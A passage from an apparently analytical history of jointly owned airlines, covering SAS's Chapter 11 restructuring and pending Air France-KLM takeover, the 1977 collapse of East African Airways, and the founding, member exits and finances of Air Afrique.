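The rescue did not last. In the spring of 2022 SAS announced that it wanted to turn about 20 billion kronor of debt into shares and raise at least 9.5 billion in new equity. On 7 June the Swedish government said it would put in no more money. It was willing to exchange what SAS owed it for shares, but did not intend to be a long-term owner. Three days later the Danish government said that it would write off debt and invest, provided private investors did so too, and that it was prepared to hold as much as 30% of the airline. It cited Denmark's need for good air connections and Copenhagen's importance as a hub.

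Denmark and Sweden had both put money into SAS in 2020, when it seemed that the airline would otherwise stop flying in the middle of a pandemic. By 2022 other airlines were flying again and could take over many of its routes. Denmark stood to lose long-distance flights from Copenhagen, which were harder to replace because they depend on passengers whom SAS brings in from all over Scandinavia. Sweden had the head office, which does not generate that kind of traffic.

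On 5 July 2022, a day after many of its pilots went on strike, SAS filed for Chapter 11 in the United States. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it renegotiates its debts and leases, and the court can impose the resulting plan on creditors who object. SAS opened a parallel reorganisation in Sweden in March 2024 and completed both on 28 August 2024.

By then the old owners' investment was worth little, according to SAS's annual report. In October 2023 the company's liabilities exceeded its assets by 6.1 billion kronor. The reorganisation cancelled all 7.3 billion existing shares, so Denmark and Sweden both lost their entire old holdings. It also cancelled hybrid bonds with a face value of 7.6 billion kronor, most of which belonged to the two governments. The bondholders recovered 509 million kronor, or less than 7%.

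Denmark remained an owner only because it invested again, alongside the American investment firm Castlelake, the Danish company Lind Invest and the airline group Air France-KLM. Skift (2024) valued the deal at nearly $1.2 billion. The group bought new shares and lent SAS $725 million through convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders may later exchange for shares. Castlelake ended up with 32.0% of the company, Denmark with 26.4%, Air France-KLM with 19.9%, Lind Invest with 8.6% and other shareholders with 13.1%.

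| | Sweden | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | 21.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| End of 2017 | 14.8% | 14.2% | 9.9% |
| End of 2020 | 21.8% | 21.8% | none |
| From August 2024 | none | 26.4% | none |

### A majority owner in Paris

Air France-KLM probably kept its stake just below 20% because, as ch-aviation points out, the Commission examines holdings under that level less strictly. Within days of the deal, SAS left Star Alliance for SkyTeam, Air France and KLM's alliance. On 4 July 2025 Air France-KLM (2025) announced plans to buy out Castlelake and Lind Invest, which would raise its holding to 60.5% and give it most of the seats on the board. The price depends on SAS's results when the sale closes.

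The purchase had not closed by the beginning of December 2026. The original aim was to close in the second half of 2026, and in July the SAS chief executive, Anko van der Werff, still hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to Up in the Sky's *Europese airline hoopt dit jaar op overname door Air France-KLM* (2026). By November the target had moved to the first quarter of 2027 and depended on whether the Commission would accept the concessions Air France-KLM had offered, as Rzeczpospolita's *Air France-KLM zmienia nazwę. Nowy szyld przed przejęciem kontroli nad SAS-em* reports. Comiteau (2026) also reports, in *Air France-KLM to rebrand as Aravel Group*, that SAS will join the group in 2027 if regulators agree.

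Denmark would keep its 26.4% and its seats on the board, but it would lose any ordinary vote in which it disagreed with the shareholder that held 60.5%. In the consortium, it had the same vote as Sweden and could win any vote with one ally. The group's parent company in Paris is to decide on strategy, investment, network planning and fleet for all its airlines, according to ABC Color's *Air France-KLM cambiará su nombre a Aravel Group para reforzar su identidad* (2026).

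Denmark may still get most of what it paid for. Rzeczpospolita reports that Copenhagen is to become Air France-KLM's third main hub, after Paris and Amsterdam, and SAS's management already calls it "Scandinavia's global hub". Danish and French interests coincide as long as Air France-KLM finds this profitable. If the group wanted to move long-distance flights to Amsterdam, Denmark would have to rely on whatever protection it had negotiated as a minority shareholder.

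### What remains of the consortium agreement

It is unclear whether the 1951 SAS agreement is still in force. The text that gives a 2040 expiry date is a marked-up version from March 2019, with 2040 marked beside the original 2020. It looks like a proposal and does not prove that the three companies adopted the extension. If they did not, and made no other arrangement, the agreement expired on 30 September 2020.

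The agreement hardly matters to the three governments any more. Its parties are SAS Danmark, SAS Norge and SAS Sverige, which have all belonged to SAS AB since 2001. SAS AB left the stock exchange in August 2024. The agreement's rules on equal votes, expulsion and competition would restrain independent partners, but they have little force between subsidiaries with the same parent. They never bound the shareholders of SAS AB, which is why Norway could sell its shares and Sweden could refuse to put in more money without breaking them. The agreement may still have helped show foreign governments which national company held which route rights.

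The older liabilities have lasted longer. ch-aviation's *SAS faces Swiss bond claim despite Chapter 11 exit* reports that a group of bondholders is claiming 127.2 million Swiss francs on a bond about forty years old. They argue that the American proceedings did not cancel the debt. The bond dates from when the three parent companies were each liable for everything SAS owed.

### Failure or orderly end

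SAS carried 28.3 million passengers in the year to October 2025 and made a pre-tax profit of 888 million kronor, but by then two of its three founding states owned none of it. Anyone who cites SAS as a joint airline that lasted should therefore count only the years of joint ownership, starting in 1951 or with the first joint flights in 1946. Those years ended with Norway's sale in 2018 if joint ownership requires all three states, or in August 2024 if two are enough.

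There is a good case that this was an orderly end. The states had joined forces to get route rights and to fill aircraft that none could fill alone, and European law, alliances and low-cost airlines had since given them other ways to do both. When Norway left, nobody had to divide a fleet or negotiate new treaties. The airline survived its bankruptcy, and the Swedish government could decline to put in money without preventing the Danish government from investing.

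But if the reasons for joint ownership had gone by about 2000, the governments were slow to act on it. They put money into SAS in 2009 and 2010 and lent to it in 2012. Two of them rescued it in 2020 and lost nearly all of that investment. Norway had sold at a good moment, but Sweden left when its shares were about to become worthless. It is generous to call the outcome "orderly" for Swedish taxpayers, or for the private shareholders who lost everything at the same time.

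Joint ownership probably caused only part of those losses. Hungary's Malév and Italy's Alitalia each had a single state behind them, yet Malév closed in 2012 and Alitalia in 2021. Having three owners in three countries did add costs, such as duplicated administration and several sets of unions, but a purely Swedish or Danish SAS would have faced the same low-cost rivals and pandemic.

If the old consortium had still existed in 2022, a Swedish refusal to cover losses would have left the Danish parent company liable to lenders for Sweden's three sevenths as well as its own share. Denmark would have had to pay or let its own company fail too. The single share introduced in 2001 spared Denmark that choice, but it also removed most of what had made leaving expensive. No government left SAS during the half century of the old contract, but the first left within seventeen years of the reform.

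## East African Airways: equal shares, unequal benefits and a sudden end in 1977

Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania held equal shares in East African Airways from 1970, unlike the owners of SAS. The airline nevertheless stopped flying on 2 February 1977 because it could not pay for fuel.

A few years before East African Airways ended in 1977, other governments could have taken it as a model. ICAO's *Report on the East African Airways Corporation* gave states considering a joint airline an article on the corporation's constitution, which Tanzania's representative had supplied.

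### Who owned the airline and who controlled it

When the airline began flying in 1946, Kenya held 68% of it, Uganda 23%, and Tanganyika and Zanzibar, which later united as Tanzania, together held 9%. In 1965 BOAC, Britain's state-owned long-distance airline, took 53%. The governments held the other 47% in the same proportions as before, so Kenya's share fell to 32%. BOAC sold its stake in 1970, and the three governments divided the ownership equally.

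| | Kenya | Uganda | Tanzania | BOAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1946 | 68% | 23% | 9% | none |
| From 1965 | 32% | 11% | 4% | 53% |
| From 1970 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | none |

A British company almost certainly did not take control of the airline just after the three countries became independent, as it would have if these were ordinary shares. Under the founding order of 1945 (The London Gazette, 1945), the colonial governors, meeting as a joint Authority, appointed the chairman and the other five board members and could dismiss them at any time. The airline's "stock" was a loan secured on its property and revenues, and holding it gave nobody a seat on the board.

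Hansard's *Industrial Development Certificates*, a set of British parliamentary answers from 1966, lists BOAC's investments. It includes Gulf Aviation, in which BOAC also held 53%, among the subsidiaries. It lists East African Airways separately, with no percentage, as £250,000 of 3% stock due in 1975. The East African governments had raised £221,500 in 1949. If that was all the stock they held, BOAC's £250,000 was 53% of the total, so BOAC's 53% of East African Airways was probably its share of the money lent to the airline.

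BOAC must still have had some influence, since it trained crews and gave technical advice. But from 1967 the three states and their presidents appointed all ten directors. This also helped the airline satisfy the nationality rule.

The equal split of 1970 was meant to end quarrels over control and to answer the complaint that Kenya gained most from services all three countries owned. According to the Government of Kenya's *Government Guarantee of Bank Overdraft Facilities to be Extended to East African* (1970), each government was to hold K£150,000 of stock and guarantee a bank overdraft of K£250,000. Kenya already held 68% of the original £221,500, or about £150,600, so it probably had no more stock to buy. Uganda had to add roughly £99,000 and Tanzania £130,000, if Kenyan and British pounds are counted as equal, as they were when the governments first subscribed.

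It is hard to see what Uganda and Tanzania got for this money. They had appointed as many directors as Kenya since 1967, and buying stock did not move any jobs or flights out of Nairobi. The sums were also small for an airline that had sold almost £15 million worth of transport in 1968. It paid for its jets mainly with loans, and the British Aircraft Corporation offered a loan for the airline's fourth Super VC10, a long-distance airliner. Equal shares did not settle who would pay if ticket sales no longer covered those loans, which mattered more than how the stock was divided.

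### Growth and the first deficit

The airline started with six small propeller aircraft hired from BOAC. In 1946 it carried 9,403 passengers and lost £25,483. By 1960 it carried 150,000 passengers a year and had revenue of £4.34 million. It made a profit every year in the 1960s. In 1968 it carried 421,989 passengers and had sales of £14.89 million, its highest recorded figure.

East African Airways' workforce grew from just over 1,500 in 1960 to 5,060 in 1970, about as fast as its passenger numbers. It carried about 100 passengers per employee in both years, although many were travelling much further by 1970. In 1969 it offered less than a quarter as much capacity per employee as the American airline TWA. The comparison is harsh because TWA had a vastly larger home market, but it suggests that East African Airways would struggle if it ever had to compete on price.

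East African Airways recorded its first deficit in 1971. Charter airlines were taking passengers on all its routes, and it could not cut its fixed costs to match. Local banks withdrew credit the same year, which made it difficult to buy spare parts. The oil crisis raised fuel prices at the end of 1973, too late to explain the first loss.

The airline's recorded sales figure for 1973, £4.74 million, is probably wrong. It is 68% below the peak, yet the airline carried 553,800 passengers that year, 31% more than in 1968. If the figure were right, revenue per passenger would have fallen from about £35 to less than £9. Cheap charter flights could have forced some fares down, but not by three quarters across a whole network. The figure may cover only some months or routes, and it is not evidence that sales collapsed. The airline was certainly losing money by the mid-1970s, but the amount is unknown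 because its accounts for those years are missing.

### Whose jobs

The governments wanted Africans to replace the Europeans who ran the airline, and each also wanted a fair number of the jobs for its own citizens. They had more success with the first aim.

In 1960 all the airline's pilots were European men. Africans made up 44% of the staff, mostly in the worst-paid jobs. Their share fell to 34% in 1965 because the airline was growing and required qualifications that few Africans had yet had a chance to get. It trained people quickly after that. At the end of 1967 it had 34 Africans at flying schools in the United States and Britain, paid for by the airline and the governments, and by 1970 Africans were 75% of the workforce.

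Some senior Kenyan officials doubted the results of replacing foreign staff. Lycett (1975) recalls that Charles Njonjo, Kenya's attorney-general, had got into trouble for saying he would not fly with one of the airline's African pilots without first checking the pilot's record. But the airline made a profit in every year between 1965 and 1970, when it was replacing foreigners fastest, so this policy probably did not cause its later losses.

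Sharing jobs between the countries was harder. The airline's policy was to divide them equally, but by the end about 3,000 of its 5,000 employees were Kenyan, according to Owaahh's *How one man gave Kenya Airways a head start*, a blog post that draws on the memoirs of a Kenyan intelligence officer. An equal hiring policy can't do much about this while the workshops and offices are in one city, because most mechanics, clerks and drivers come from nearby.

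### Nairobi and Kilimanjaro

Tanzania built an international airport near Mount Kilimanjaro, not far from the Kenyan border, to speed up the shift of development away from Nairobi that the 1967 treaty had promised. Airlines hardly used it. The Standard's *How Kenya snatched Kenya Airways from under Uganda, Tanzania noses* cites a December 1976 New York Times report that foreign airlines, and East African Airways itself, were still flying to Nairobi.

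The Tanzanians saw this as proof that the partnership was rigged. President Julius Nyerere argued that Kenya had inherited more investment from the colonial period than its partners and was now treating the common services as its own property. The Kenyans replied that extra flights to Kilimanjaro were pointless if nobody wanted to go there. Tanzania had built the airport for tourists but had done little to attract them, because Nyerere's government was wary of mass tourism, which it associated with unwelcome Western values.

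Both sides had a point. Passengers preferred Nairobi because it had more connections, but it had them partly because three governments had paid for an airline based there. A manager who looked only at next year's traffic would always have chosen Nairobi, so business reasons might never have favoured Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. SAS had a similar problem with Copenhagen, but Sweden at least had the head office, whereas Nairobi had both East African Airways' hub and its head office.

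The owners also disagreed about what the airline was for. According to The Standard, Kenyans at the airline wanted large aircraft for profitable intercontinental routes. Uganda and Tanzania preferred short flights within East Africa and accused Kenya of caring too much about profit. Their preference made sense even if they were wrong about the economics, because long-distance flights brought tourists to Nairobi, while internal flights served towns in Uganda and Tanzania.

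It is also unclear whether the Kenyans were right about the profits. Owaahh blames the losses partly on long routes with too few passengers, but we can't settle the question without route accounts for the 1970s. The founding order, printed in The London Gazette, already required a government to pay for any loss-making service it demanded. This rule could resolve disputes over the cost of flights to a remote district, but not over where the airline should have its hub.

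### The presidents stop meeting

The airline was one of four corporations that belonged to the East African Community, along with the railways, the harbours, and posts and telecommunications. The three presidents, who made up the Authority, were in charge of all four. In colonial times, if the governors disagreed about air transport, the Secretary of State in London decided. Nobody could do the same for the presidents, so the system depended on their willingness to meet.

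In January 1971 Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote. Nyerere, a friend of Obote, gave him refuge and refused to recognise the new government. Nyerere also chaired the Community, and only the chairman could call a meeting of the Authority. According to *Economic and Political Causes of the Collapse of the East African Community* (Fossey-Warren, 2021), he never called another.

At first this seemed to do little harm. In 1973 the Community's secretary general told American diplomats that it helped his officials, who no longer had to wait for the presidents' approval. Routine work could continue for years this way. But the officials could not settle disputes between the governments, such as how much each should pay or whether Tanzania should get a larger part of the airline, and these accumulated.

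The countries had many other quarrels. In 1974 a dispute over Kenyan lorries damaging roads in northern Tanzania led both countries to ban travel and expel each other's citizens. In February 1976 Amin laid claim to part of Kenya. By August 1975 Lycett was already wondering whether East African Airways would survive.

### The ticket money

The airline sold tickets in all three countries and paid many of its bills from Nairobi. Suppose its Kampala office sold a ticket to London for the equivalent of £200 in Ugandan shillings. The airline needed foreign currency to pay for fuel, landing fees abroad and the instalments on its aircraft. If the Ugandan government kept the money in Uganda, the airline still flew the passenger, and someone else had to cover those bills. Uganda kept the whole £200, but the shortfall affected all three owners. Any of them could do this as long as at least one of the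 others kept paying.

The Community's other corporations had the same trouble, and the evidence about them is better. Whang (2016), in *The Collapse of a Regional Institution*, used business records in Nairobi to study the railways. They ran into a crisis in 1974 because the regions did not send their revenue to headquarters. He concludes that a shortage of foreign currency could not fully explain this and that national rivalry was decisive.

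The World Bank's *East African Community* file, from the papers of its president Robert McNamara, makes poverty a more plausible explanation. The corporations had been late in repaying the Bank since February 1973. Bank staff blamed the insolvency of the railways, a lack of agreement on how to share the debts, and a shortage of foreign currency that hit Uganda hardest. Even so, Uganda had paid better than they expected until early 1976.

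Then Amin claimed Kenyan territory. Each of the three governments had guaranteed the Bank's loans to the corporations in full, just as each SAS partner was liable for all of SAS's debts. Kenyan and Tanzanian officials didn't dispute this, but told the Bank that they would pay only their own countries' shares. Despite the joint guarantee, neither government was willing to pay for a partner it regarded as an enemy, because being seen to do so had become politically impossible.

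In April 1976 the Bank suspended its payments to the corporations, and at the end of May the three governments agreed in Arusha, Tanzania, on how much each would contribute. So they could still reach a deal when an outsider put pressure on all of them. But none of the three overdue loans was to the airline, and none of the airline's creditors seems to have had as much power over the governments.

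Kenya probably withheld money too, as Uganda and Tanzania did. Owaahh describes a Kenyan employee at the port of Mombasa who moved a large sum from the joint harbours corporation to a government account before his superior in Dar es Salaam found out.

### The last weeks

The owners had brought in foreign managers, from the American Eastern Airlines in 1972 and from Ireland's Aer Lingus in 1976. The managers could improve the marketing or the accounts, but they couldn't make a government hand over its ticket money.

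Uganda was the first to prepare for the joint airline's end. It founded Uganda Airlines in May 1976 and started services in December, according to the enthusiasts' site Yesterday's Airlines. According to Owaahh, Kenya had been paying for East African Airways almost alone until 1976, when it decided to stop. Banks would not lend more unless Uganda and Tanzania released the ticket money.

According to Owaahh, Tanzanian officials tried in early January 1977 to keep four of the airline's aircraft in Dar es Salaam by refusing them fuel. John Kiniti, the Kenyan captain of a DC-9 jet, had already filled his tanks. The senior airport staff were away because the city's two biggest football clubs were playing each other, and Kiniti persuaded those on duty to pump some of his fuel into two smaller Fokker airliners. All three aircraft took off for Nairobi, with Kiniti flying out over the ocean with his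 radio off in case fighter jets pursued him. A second DC-9 stayed behind. The story comes from the Kenyan side and is probably embellished, but both countries clearly understood that whoever held the aircraft could start a new airline first.

The final steps came quickly:

- On 18 January, Kenya told its partners to pay their share of the operating costs by the next day, or it would "not be responsible for the consequences". It claimed that they owed about $6 million, according to Facts On File's *East African Airways Folds* (1977). The Standard describes the same sum as ticket revenue that they had refused to send.
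- On 22 January, Kenya founded Kenya Airways, which still counts this date as its birthday.
- On 31 January, the board of East African Airways met to discuss its imminent collapse. It promised to help ticket holders transfer to other airlines and to make every effort to pay staff and creditors. On the same day Kenya called off all sporting events with Tanzania, because a press statement there had called Kenya's rulers "hyenas".
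- On 2 February, the airline cancelled all its scheduled flights. It had run out of money for fuel, landing fees and wages.
- On 4 February, the first aircraft in Kenya Airways colours took off.

A government could hardly raise its share of $6 million and get it through a central bank in one day, so Kenya's ultimatum looks more like an announcement than a request. Kenya also had a replacement airline ready, at least on paper, eleven days before the joint airline stopped. Tanzanians said that Kenya had broken up the airline deliberately, and these dates support that claim. But Uganda had founded its own airline eight months earlier, and if the story about the aircraft is true, Tanzania was also getting ready.

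### What the airline owed

Facts On File put the airline's debt at $10.8 million when it closed. Owaahh gives $120 million, and Yesterday's Airlines repeats that figure, apparently from Owaahh. If the lower figure is right, the $6 million that Kenya demanded would have covered more than half of the debt, and the airline failed largely because its owners held back money. But $6 million is only 5% of $120 million, so if the higher figure is right, a single payment of that size would not have saved the airline.

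The smaller figure may count only bills that were already due, such as fuel, landing fees and wages. The larger one includes long-term debts. It covers $43 million owed to the Kenyan government, $12 million to the clearing house through which airlines settle what they owe each other, and a large sum to Britain's Export Credits Guarantee Department, which had backed the purchase of the VC10s.

Even this doesn't quite reconcile the two figures. Airlines normally settle their clearing-house balances every month, so the $12 million should count as a bill already due, and it alone exceeds $10.8 million. Perhaps someone added up the larger total after the liquidation, when more claims had come in. The larger total is also retrospective, with no published balance sheet to support it. But an airline still paying for four long-distance jets could easily have owed far more than $10.8 million, so the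 smaller figure is probably incomplete.

Its owners were not directly responsible for all of this. On 1 March 1977 a British member of parliament, Dr Glyn, complained that the three governments had failed to meet their obligations to the airline's former staff, and asked whether Britain would suspend their traffic rights if they restricted British ones. According to Hansard (1977), the minister, Clinton Davis, answered that the staff's claims appeared to be against the company rather than the governments, and that he saw no reason to interfere with the rights Britain had agreed with the three states. This greatly helped Kenya Airways, which could fly to London under Kenya's own traffic rights.

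### Aircraft, a closed border and a mediator

Dividing the fleet among three national registers gave the owners little protection when the airline closed, because where each of the three DC-9s was standing mattered more than where it was registered. The DC-9 that Kiniti flew to Nairobi was registered in Tanzania but went to Kenya Airways. The one he left in Dar es Salaam was registered in Kenya but became the first aircraft of the new Air Tanzania, officially on lease from Kenya Airways. The third was registered in Uganda and also ended up in Kenya. The British export credit agency repossessed and sold the four VC10s.

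Kenya kept the airline's assets in Nairobi, which included most of what it needed to run a new airline. It could argue that it was recovering its $43 million. Nyerere regarded this as theft. In February he closed the border with Kenya and seized Kenyan lorries, cars and private planes. He told the New York Times that Kenya had already broken up the harbours corporation, closed the railway headquarters and seized ships on Lake Victoria, and had now grounded the airline.

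The Community lasted only a few months longer. The governments could not agree on an interim budget. A Kenyan minister announced that the Community had ceased to exist for lack of funds, and some of his colleagues reportedly celebrated with champagne.

A Swiss mediator, Victor Umbricht, then had to work out what each of the three governments should get. On 5 February 1980 he told McNamara that everyone had underestimated how difficult this would be. The governments detested each other, and there were no records of the Community's assets, so he had to begin by making lists. The Kenyans were reluctant to help because they had kept most of the property, but he had found out about it from other sources.

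Umbricht thought that Kenya had too large a share of the assets, Uganda far too little, and Tanzania probably slightly more than it deserved. His judgement about Tanzania's share doesn't fit the Tanzanian view that Kenya had robbed both its partners. He also rejected Tanzania's claim for the economic damage that the break-up had caused. He expected all three governments to attack his report.

Relations were only beginning to improve in January 1980, when the three presidents held their first formal summit since before Amin's coup, and the border between Tanzania and Kenya was still shut (The Christian Science Monitor, *Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania meet to warm up ties*, 1980). The governments did not settle the division of the Community's assets until 1984, seven years after the airline's last flight. SAS had exit rules, and Malaysia and Singapore had negotiated how to divide their airline before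 the split took effect, but the East African owners took whatever assets they could and argued about their value afterwards.

### Three new airlines

Kenya Airways had the easiest start. It leased two Boeing 707s with their crews from British Midland for the route to Frankfurt and London, and used the aircraft from Dar es Salaam on routes closer to home. In 1978 it carried 356,894 passengers, almost two thirds as many as the joint airline had carried in 1973.

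Kenya Airways was not well run, however. Kenyan governments gave its top posts to politicians and their friends, and it lost money in many years, including about $50 million in 1991–92 and $30 million in 1993–94. In 1992 a former British Airways manager, Brian Davies, took charge. The government sold most of its shares in 1996, when the Dutch airline KLM took 26%, and Kenya Airways became one of the most profitable airlines in Africa. After 2012 it bought more aircraft than it could afford, and the government had to rescue it and became its largest shareholder again. It is still flying, and The Aviator Africa reports that it and Qatar Airways agreed to sell seats on each other's flights from October 2025.

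Uganda Airlines and Air Tanzania did worse. According to Flight International, South African Airways considered buying into Uganda Airlines but ran into legal obstacles and turned to Air Tanzania instead, and Uganda Airlines collapsed in May 2001. (A new state airline has used the name since 2019.) Kenya Airways offered to take over Air Tanzania in 2002, but the Tanzanian government preferred to sell 49% to South African Airways for $10 million. Kenya Airways then took a stake in another Tanzanian carrier and called for East Africa to return to a joint airline.

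### Competing explanations

The airline's losses can't fully explain its closure, because losses alone seldom close a state airline. Kenya Airways lost money repeatedly after 1977 but kept flying because one government was willing to pay. East African Airways needed money from three governments, and two of them were withholding what they already owed. The railways and harbours didn't compete with European charter airlines but were breaking up at the same time, which also suggests that the main cause lay outside aviation. Without the losses, though, the airline might have survived the quarrel. It could have paid for its own fuel, as it had in the 1960s, and no government would have had to decide whether to rescue it.

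Fossey-Warren blames the governments' failure to talk to each other and their unwillingness to take responsibility for the Community. He may give diplomacy too much weight, because he relies on radio broadcasts and American diplomatic cables, which contain a lot about what politicians said about each other and little about ticket sales or aircraft loans. Still, the timing supports him, since the governments had disagreed about Nairobi for years without stopping the airline, but after 1971 they had nowhere to bargain over it.

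The final break was mainly between Kenya and Tanzania, whose border was still closed after Amin had lost power. Those two governments had their own dispute over who gained from the Community, which would probably have existed under any Ugandan president. But Amin was the reason the presidents stopped meeting, and his claim on Kenyan territory made it harder for anyone to cover Uganda's debts.

This dispute also affected what each owner stood to lose. Uganda and Tanzania got a smaller return on each shilling they sent to Nairobi, so they had less reason to send it. Kenya had the hub, the workshops and about three fifths of the staff, and could replace the joint airline within days. It therefore had the most to gain from the airline but could also most easily do without its partners. The equal shares of 1970 solved neither problem. If Tanzania had received a real maintenance base or a second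 hub, the airline would have cost more to run, but Kenya would have found it harder to carry on alone.

A later venture suggests that the problem of sharing gains did not depend on Kenya or on the leaders of the 1970s. In the 1990s Uganda and Tanzania joined South African Airways in SA Alliance Air, which flew long-distance routes. It had few connecting passengers because the national airlines guarded their regional routes. Flight International called a merger with Uganda Airlines the sensible course, but national pride and the lack of a fair formula for dividing gains and losses prevented it. SA Alliance Air closed in October 2000 after losing about $50 million.

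## Air Afrique: eleven owners and one airline

Air Afrique began with eleven state owners, compared with three for East African Airways, yet it lasted about ten years longer. The founders were former French colonies in West and Central Africa, most of them independent for less than a year. Colonial transport had run from the interior to the coast and from there to Europe, so people often travelled between two African countries by way of Paris. The new governments wanted an airline that would connect their countries. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny of the Ivory Coast promoted the idea hardest. SenePlus' *Air Afrique, un rêve panafricain* quotes the memoirs of Gervais Koffi Djondo, who calls Houphouët-Boigny the project's travelling salesman and attributes this role to the Ivory Coast's economic weight.

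### What the Treaty of Yaoundé laid down

The governments signed the treaty in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 28 March 1961. According to the magazine Airways, they put up 66% of the airline's capital of about 500 million CFA francs, a currency tied to the French franc. Two French airlines, Air France and the privately owned UAT (later UTA), put up 17% each.

*Les organisations régionales africaines* (Belaouane-Gherari and Gherari, 1988) contains the treaty and the company's statutes. Every state had to hold an equal share, at first 6%, so Chad held as much as the far richer Ivory Coast.

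Raising new capital or changing the statutes required two thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, and votes were proportional to shares. The eleven governments together held 66%, just under two thirds, so if this rule dates from 1961, they could do neither without French consent. That probably changed in 1968, when Togo joined. A new member could take its shares from the French side, and a later version of the statutes gives the French 28% and the states 72%, which matches twelve states with 6% each.

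Equal shares also limited how much capital the company could raise, which mattered more in the 1990s. Because any issue of new shares had to keep the states' stakes equal, the company could raise only as much from each government as the poorest could pay, unless somebody else lent the poorest the money. Air Afrique's statutes did not allow a state to decline to invest and accept a smaller stake, as an owner could in SAS after it went public in 2001.

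Each state had at least two seats on the board, so governments filled more than twenty of them. The board elected one of its members as president by a simple majority and could dismiss him the same way. The president also ran the airline from day to day. A government could recall its directors at any time, so the president depended on directors who depended on their ministers. SAS gave up a board of this kind in 1962.

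The treaty also set up a committee of the transport ministers, which met at least once a year and dealt with route rights. Each state still negotiated its own air services agreements with foreign governments, but it had to send the drafts to the other ministers and try to follow their opinion, so as not to harm the joint company. The ministers could not veto an agreement. Chad kept the option of giving a local airline up to half of its rights on routes to nearby countries.

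ICAO later published the text as *Treaty on Air Transport in Africa*, for governments considering a shared airline. ICAO expected the coming jumbo jets and supersonic airliners to make competition harder for small carriers.

### Six months' notice

A state could leave Air Afrique at any time by giving six months' notice. The other states then bought its shares in equal parts. If they and the departing state could not agree on what it was owed, experts decided. The departing state also had to let the airline remove or sell its property there. Kenya had no such duty when East African Airways closed.

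Leaving Air Afrique was much easier than leaving under the SAS agreement. A member needed no reason and could start a rival airline the next day.

Buying out one departing state was also inexpensive for the others. The later statutes put the capital at 1.5 billion CFA francs. If that was still the figure in 1971, Cameroon's 6% had a face value of 90 million, and the eleven remaining states would each have paid about 8 million, or some 160,000 French francs. Losing Cameroon's passengers cost them far more than its shares.

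### Two of the richer members leave

Cameroon was the first state to leave. Saraba's *Impossible n'est pas Camerounais*, a magazine essay by an employee of Douala airport, attributes the departure to a quarrel between Cameroon's president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, and President Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire. Ahidjo wanted Air Afrique to move its headquarters from Abidjan to Douala, which had more traffic than any other African city on the network. He also complained that too few Cameroonians held senior posts. The two presidents never agreed. The essay relies partly on the memories of airport staff, but the complaint is familiar from the Nairobi case, and the traffic argument is at least specific.

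Ahidjo founded Cameroon Airlines on 26 July 1971 and took his country out of Air Afrique in September. The new airline first flew on 1 November, from Douala to Yaoundé. Cameroon could have run that route as a member, because the treaty left domestic flights to each state, but it could not have kept the Paris route for itself. Paris became the new airline's most profitable destination.

Gabon followed in 1976 according to *Prospects for a West African airline* (Fadugba, 1985), or in 1977 according to ICAO. Both may be right, since a government that gave notice in the second half of 1976 would have left in 1977. Sierra Leone joined in 1977 and left the next year. Mali joined in 1992, which brought the number of state owners back to eleven. But Cameroon and Gabon had been among the richer members, and under the equality rule a poorer membership meant less capital.

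Cameroon and Gabon benefited from leaving Air Afrique, but only for a time. Cameroon Airlines did well in the 1970s. By the 1990s officials were flying on it without paying, sometimes with their whole families, and in 2005 France banned it from the Paris route on safety grounds. Air Gabon failed in 2006, and Cameroon Airlines closed in 2008, six years after Air Afrique.

Resentment of the Ivory Coast continued after Cameroon left. Oxford Analytica's *WEST AFRICA*, which analyses the airline's collapse, has the headings "Regional resentment" and "Ivoirien hegemony". The nominal head offices in the other capitals did little to prevent this resentment, since most of the work stayed in Abidjan. But in the airline's last twelve years the top job went to a Frenchman, a former manager of Air Mauritius, a Senegalese and an American, so the grievance was probably more about where the airline spent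 its money and hired its staff than about who was in charge.

### A shareholder that flew the same routes

UTA flew between France and the same African countries as Air Afrique. Fadugba writes that by the mid-1980s UTA held 28% of Air Afrique through a company called Sodetraf, though Belaouane-Gherari and Gherari describe Sodetraf as a joint creation of UTA and Air France. Some Air Afrique officials were furious that their airline came second to its own shareholder, and people in the industry said UTA was making large profits at Air Afrique's expense.

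UTA had an incentive to carry passengers itself. If a passenger to Abidjan brought in 100 francs of profit, UTA kept all 100 when he flew with UTA and at most 28 when he flew with Air Afrique. The SAS partners had ruled out this conflict with a non-compete clause, but neither the Treaty of Yaoundé nor Air Afrique's statutes contained one. The member states had promised to designate Air Afrique to use their own route rights, but this did not stop UTA from competing, because it flew under France's rights.

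Air Afrique relied on UTA for vital technical support. In mid-1982 Africans still made up only a third of its pilots and other technical flight crew. Both sides admitted to what Fadugba called "matrimonial differences", but a split seemed unlikely. ICAO records that UTA's shareholding passed to Air France's financial arm in the early 1990s. New shareholders also came in, including the parcel company DHL and the French development bank. The conflict of interest now involved Air France, a much bigger airline.

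### Thin routes and free seats

Few people flew between West African cities. A study for ECOWAS, the region's economic community, counted 120 possible routes between its members' sixteen capitals. According to Fadugba, only ten carried more than 20,000 passengers a year, or about 27 a day in each direction. An airline that served every owner was bound to fly many half-empty aircraft.

In 1984 Air Afrique tried to save money by dropping a stop at a city in Burkina Faso. The country's government said it would reconsider its membership. Officials explained that it wanted to stay but did not want to suffer unfairly for the airline's financial problems. The owners of East African Airways had agreed that a government should pay for a loss-making service it demanded. The Treaty of Yaoundé had no such rule and left domestic flights to separate agreements with each state, so every cut could become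 an argument about membership. Burkina Faso remained an owner until the airline closed.

The governments were also bad customers. Air Afrique had sales of 80.4 billion CFA francs in 1980, but in 1983 it lost 3.4 billion CFA francs (68 million French francs). Belaouane-Gherari and Gherari attribute the loss to too many employees, strikes by flight crews, and civil servants' tickets that the member states had not paid for. A New York Times report carried by the Taipei Times in June 2001 also mentions business-class seats for ministers' girlfriends. The size of the unpaid bills is unclear.

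Joint ownership encouraged this. Ten states shared 72% of the capital, so a government that took a seat worth 100,000 francs bore only about 7,200 francs of the loss as a shareholder, and the other owners bore the rest. But Cameroon Airlines had a single government behind it and had the same problem, so shared ownership can't have been the only cause of free travel for officials.

### Roland-Billecart and the Airbuses

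By the late 1980s the owners needed help and turned to France. In 1989 a senior French official, Yves Roland-Billecart, took over as president. He dismissed 1,600 employees and brought in French managers, which the staff resented from the start, according to FlightGlobal. He replaced the fleet with new Airbuses, including five A310s that Air Afrique bought on credit.

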